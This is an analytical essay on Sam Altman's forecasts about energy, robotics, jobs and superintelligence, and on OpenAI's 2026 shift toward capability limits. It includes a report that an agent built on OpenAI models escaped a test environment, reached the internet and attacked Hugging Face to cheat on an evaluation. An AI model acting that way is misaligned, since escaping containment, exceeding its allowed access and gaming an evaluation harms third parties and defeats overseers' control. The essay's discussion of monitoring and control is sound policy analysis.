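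Electricity is another constraint. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman what he would want more of to get more computing power, and Altman answered "Electrons." He expected natural gas to ease the shortage in the short term and fusion and solar power to dominate in the long term. By July 2026 he ranked transistors first and energy second, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interview with the YouTube channel Relentless. The tightest constraint can evidently change within a year, and when one eases, another limits growth. Altman told Stratechery that electricity, power equipment, chip plants and consumer demand all have to grow together.

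Data centres also need permits, which robots can't produce and which public opposition is making harder to get. By August 2026, Tangermann was calling Altman the backlash's public enemy number one in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (2026). In the November elections, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, Political Wire reported that month. Within days, OpenAI published a "National Community Compact" and a policy blueprint for its sites. A reader quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) took this as a response to the results. Altman has also thought about taking people on tours of a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to the July transcript in 龙.

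Local votes won't necessarily cap the world's supply of computing power, because companies can move to more welcoming places or offer residents more in return. But the votes do slow construction, and cheaper construction may worsen the conflict by letting companies propose more sites at once.

### Would intelligence cost little more than electricity?

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity, which would require nearly every other cost of running AI to disappear. 80,000 Hours uses a figure of about $2 an hour to run an AI chip. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for 15 cents of that. The other $1.85 goes on the chip, the building, staff and suppliers' profits.

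If automation made all of those ten times cheaper, an hour would cost about 34 cents, a sixth of today's cost, but electricity would still be less than half the bill. The other costs would have to fall about 110-fold for electricity to reach 90% of it. Even if they fell to zero, an hour would be only 13 times cheaper than today. Larger savings would have to come from cheaper electricity, or from chips and models that use less of it for each answer.

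Removing wages from the supply chain wouldn't be enough for a 110-fold fall. A chip's price also covers the cost of the machines that made it and the maker's profit, which stays high while chips are scarce. Robots would also have to make those machines cheaply, and chip makers would have to compete hard enough to pass the savings on. Altman's conclusion would follow if closure were almost complete and there were plenty of competition, but with partial closure the remaining scarce inputs would keep the price well above the cost of electricity.

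### OpenAI's own robots

OpenAI has started and stopped work on robots before. An early project, Dactyl, used simulation to train a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The company wound down its robotics team in 2020, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later attributed the decision to a lack of robot data and a more efficient route to AGI (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). OpenAI rebuilt the team in 2024 and announced a partnership with the start-up Figure to develop AI for humanoids. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI.

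OpenAI is now developing its own humanoid robot. *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) reports that Altman expects "a cool demo in 2027" but thinks humanoids will take several more years to become common on the streets. He considers the body less important than the "brain", the AI that turns camera and sensor data into movement. The Israeli report *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* (גינזבורג, 2026) says the robots should go first to factories and data centres, and perhaps later to homes.

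In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved the stand-alone team. Its researchers joined the main research organisation, and its applied and hardware staff moved to the product division. OpenAI told Shao that this would speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on models such as Sora, which generates video and so has to capture something of how objects move. They then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the change to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

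It could also be a retreat. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter. Altman had told staff to give up "side quests", and the company had already dropped Sora. When Shao visited a robotics conference in Austin that week, the booth OpenAI had registered was empty.

OpenAI's explanation is believable for the researchers, since people who know robots could help train a general model if it can already do some robotic tasks. The explanation is weaker for hardware. A better model doesn't set up a factory, and a hardware group inside a product division may have to compete for money with software that sells today. In October OpenAI was still advertising 27 robotics jobs, some of them in manufacturing hardware at scale. Whether it fills those jobs will be better evidence of its plans than the reorganisation is.

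Altman's forecast that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world is modest, since factory robots have done such tasks for decades. According to 龙, he described a more demanding milestone in July 2026, saying he expects robotics to have its ChatGPT moment within two to three years, when ordinary people can give a robot an instruction and watch it carry out the task. That would be in 2028 or 2029, and such a robot would still be far from able to run a refinery. If there were a million capable humanoids by 2030 and their number doubled every three years, there would be about ten million by 2040. The "wildly abundant" energy that Altman expects in the 2030s would then have to come mostly from ordinary construction.

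Robots already do some of the work of making robots. Forethought describes today's physical production as a mixture of human labour and specialised machines, with people in charge. Newer systems are more flexible. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, reports on Walden Robotics, whose factory robots keep learning on the job and ask for help when they need it, so someone still has to be there. The Chinese company Xpeng recently showed its IRON humanoid walking off the production line. In Altman's loop, robots would also have to run the line and the mines and chip plants that supply it.

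## How fast can society absorb superintelligence?

The need for mines, permits and chip plants slows physical change, which gives people time to get used to it. Research and office work have fewer such constraints, so Altman's claim that people will manage change there depends on how quickly workers, employers and governments can adjust. Between 2025 and 2026, he came to rely less on their ability to do so.

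### Releasing models early

OpenAI's long-standing answer is iterative deployment, which means releasing models early, while each is only somewhat more capable than the last, so that society can adjust step by step. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition lets people see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. He thought it safest to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff, because an early start leaves less spare computing power for a sudden jump and a slow takeoff leaves time to find and fix mistakes.

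In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) traces the policy to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He now calls that worry misplaced, and it was, but GPT-2 was a weak model, so its harmless release is poor evidence about the release of a strong one.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman also wrote that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. Three months later, he wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. It went further, suggesting that developers could agree to limit growth in frontier capability to a set rate per year, with an international authority to back the agreement. They thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime.

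### The argument for a gentle change

Altman proposed no such cap in his 2025 essays, though in February he expected some unpopular limitations for the sake of safety. He wrote in *Three Observations* that the world "will not change all at once; it never does". In June he added that people can adapt to almost anything, and that living through the singularity will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

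Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. But people get used to new tools quickly, and he thinks they will find new things to want and new work supplying them, as they did after the industrial revolution. A much richer world could also afford policies that today's world can't. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people but not much about machines.

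In November 2025 OpenAI made a similar forecast with more warnings. It expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia. It also wrote that the economic transition might be very difficult, and that the whole field might have to consider slowing down as it approached recursive self-improvement (RSI).

People have been slow to adopt AI. OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense", and even Mowshowitz, a hostile reader, accepts the point. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long reply to Altman's June essay, he thinks the world still looks fairly normal mainly because people don't know what the tools can do and don't try them. But this inertia slows customers, while the research loop runs inside a few companies that don't have to wait for them. Capability can build up there while daily life stays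 much the same, and then reach hundreds of millions of people in one product update.

Altman's comparison with an exponential curve has a similar gap, because it assumes a fixed doubling time. He writes that such a curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", so the next few years should feel no stranger than the last few. With a fixed doubling time, the curve does grow by the same multiple over any given number of years. But Altman also expects progress to keep accelerating, which means that the doubling time shrinks, while people take about as long as ever to learn a profession. If retraining takes four years, AI's capability, on some suitable scale, would grow fourfold in that time with a two-year doubling time, 16-fold with one year and 256-fold with six months. AI could therefore learn the job before the worker finishes retraining for it.

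### Would there be new jobs for people?

Mowshowitz thinks Altman's premises contradict his conclusion. If robots arrive within a few years and superintelligence by 2035, Mowshowitz can't see why most people would keep doing roughly what they do now with better tools. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to tasks the machines couldn't do, because people were still the most capable minds around. An AI that is better at everything would take the new jobs as well.

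Altman uses chess as a model. At first people beat the programs, and then the programs beat people. For a while a person and a program together could still beat a program alone, but eventually the person added nothing.

Yet people still play chess, because they want human opponents. Altman could reply that much work is like this, and Mowshowitz himself makes an exception for things that only count if a human does them. Nobody knows how many people such work could employ. It also needs customers with money to spend, and there may be too few customers if most income goes to the owners of AI and robots. Altman saw this danger in February 2025, when he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. He floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". Sharing the gains this way would take a political decision,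 which people's ability to adapt doesn't guarantee.

Mowshowitz gives Altman some credit on policy, because a society can't spend wealth it doesn't have yet and anyone who announces painful trade-offs early invites attacks from every side. He is much harsher about loss of control, because people can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to live. Altman's plan begins with solving the alignment problem, but he doesn't say how, or even that it might be hard. His claim about adaptation only applies if that step succeeds.

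### Jobs so far

Employment figures offer an early test of how fast people adjust, and researchers disagree about what they show.

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and say AI is only a possible cause.

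Young workers seem to be having the most trouble. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

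The Canadian result suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the fall. That explanation fits the French pattern less well, because a general slump should hit exposed and unexposed occupations alike. Perhaps AI has had a modest effect on top of an ordinary downturn, with its size varying by country.

None of these studies shows whole classes of jobs disappearing. For people already in work, the change has been fairly gentle so far. Most of the harm may be falling on new graduates, which a national total may not show. The 4.4 million other jobs show that the American economy still creates work, but not that wealth from AI is creating new kinds of work. All these figures measure the response to AI that still needs a lot of human help, so they are weak evidence of how fast society could absorb superintelligence.

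### Altman turns towards limits

OpenAI's language became more cautious during 2026. In April, Altman wrote in "Our principles" that there would be periods when developers, governments and international agencies had to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. TechRadar wrote in *We will learn quickly and course correct* that his wording had "softened significantly" since the 2025 essay.

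In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in "Built for broad benefit" that an international organisation should be able to slow frontier development so that society's resilience and safety work could keep pace. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* that the proposal "sits somewhat awkwardly" beside those goals. OpenAI argues in its defence that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time.

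In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Within days, Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and he still expected it to be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, University of Sydney academics Riemer and Peter (2026) replied that no singularity was under way. They use mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, in which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. They argue that today's models do neither. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the models that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. A better model requires another training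 run, which people start. They also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake humans, since AI far exceeds humans at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

They are right that people still start and direct the process. But a model with fixed parameters can still be part of a self-reinforcing loop by helping to build the next model, as OpenAI's agents already do. The missing ladder matters even less for employment, where AI only has to do a particular job well and cheaply enough. Riemer and Peter blame the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's poor security, not on an awakening mind. Mowshowitz's worry doesn't require such a mind, since a system can do great harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it.

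By September the attack had changed how Altman talked about pace. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the escape the company's biggest single wake-up call. He said OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could monitor and control it, and he wanted common standards for all the labs. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman later said came "at a real competitive cost". In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), Brockman debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the attack.

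### What changed by December

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone other than the developer decides when a limit may move, but Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier.

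Altman later discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a 6 December episode of The a16z Show, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said his confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" with nothing going wrong was "not super-high", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). He therefore wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go", which he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

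Reports of the interview differ on who would set the limits. Sanders writes that governments would have to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman asked for "common limits" that the labs would agree on. In the fuller Chinese version from AGI 2050, Altman suggests that society may want a cap on the gap between AI and people, and says that OpenAI is already discussing one with other labs. He thinks the cap needn't be permanent, because machines will get better at explaining things to us, and biology or brain implants may make people smarter.

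Altman also said that machines develop on machine time while people still live on human time. He said people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite well, and people in 2020 could roughly see 2025, but he can't confidently forecast 2029. He gives the forecasters of 2000 too much credit, but a shrinking forecast horizon is close to the usual meaning of a singularity, and it is hard to reconcile with a change that feels "manageable". Oddly, he now placed the world "on the eve of the singularity", five months after saying it was in one.

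Altman still expects AI to make society far richer, and he still wants many people and companies to have access to it. He thinks AI will be easier to learn than earlier technologies, because a child or an 85-year-old can start by talking to ChatGPT. But he has become less fond of comparing AI to the industrial revolution, whose factory shifts left many people feeling less human. He told the hosts that, if all goes well, the change will feel more like the Renaissance.

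The main change is in what Altman thinks would keep people safe. In June 2025, his plan was to solve alignment first, then spread superintelligence widely and trust society to adapt. In the November 2026 essay, he and Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, solving alignment isn't enough, and the technology itself needs a limit. The idea of a limit dates from 2023, but the reason for it is new, and it now specifically targets recursive self-improvement.

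The a16z hosts raised a proposal that labs let the public use a model before using it for automated research, which would extend iterative deployment to the research loop. Altman shared the aim but thought limits on recursive self-improvement were more important. Early release shows people what a model can do, but that knowledge doesn't help them much if the next model arrives before they have had time to respond.

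A shared limit might also suit OpenAI, whose sales had stalled by then, because its rivals would have to stop too. But the company had already put itself at some disadvantage by pausing alone and by publishing technical figures that help its competitors, which weakens the suspicion that it was acting out of self-interest.

### What a cap would slow

Those figures measure perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. Pachocki (2026) proposes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common yardstick for AI developers. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, using private code that it keeps out of the training data.

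Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. If the loss is *L*, the perplexity is *e*^*L*, and the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of *e*^(−*L*). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives two of OpenAI's losses. The third row of the table shows the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, as quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

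| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring what AI does. The table shows that models went from chatting to doing original mathematics with a fairly small change in the score. He doesn't know what the next such change will bring, so he wants to set the limit in advance.

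But labs can't yet compare their scores. Each tests on its own code, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan pointed out on 4 December. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. The labs could fix most of this if they agreed to use the same test text and measure scores per character.

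Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that pretraining is only one way to improve a model. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. If a cap covered pretraining alone, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan thinks that "may be a more dangerous path".

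In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, he found that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading labs, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress at best. In the retraining example, a six-month doubling time would become about a year, and AI's capability would grow 16-fold instead of 256-fold during a four-year course. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over, especially once labs moved their effort to work the cap didn't restrict. AI agents could speed up that work too, so a cap on perplexity would need a separate limit on automated research to do what Altman wants.
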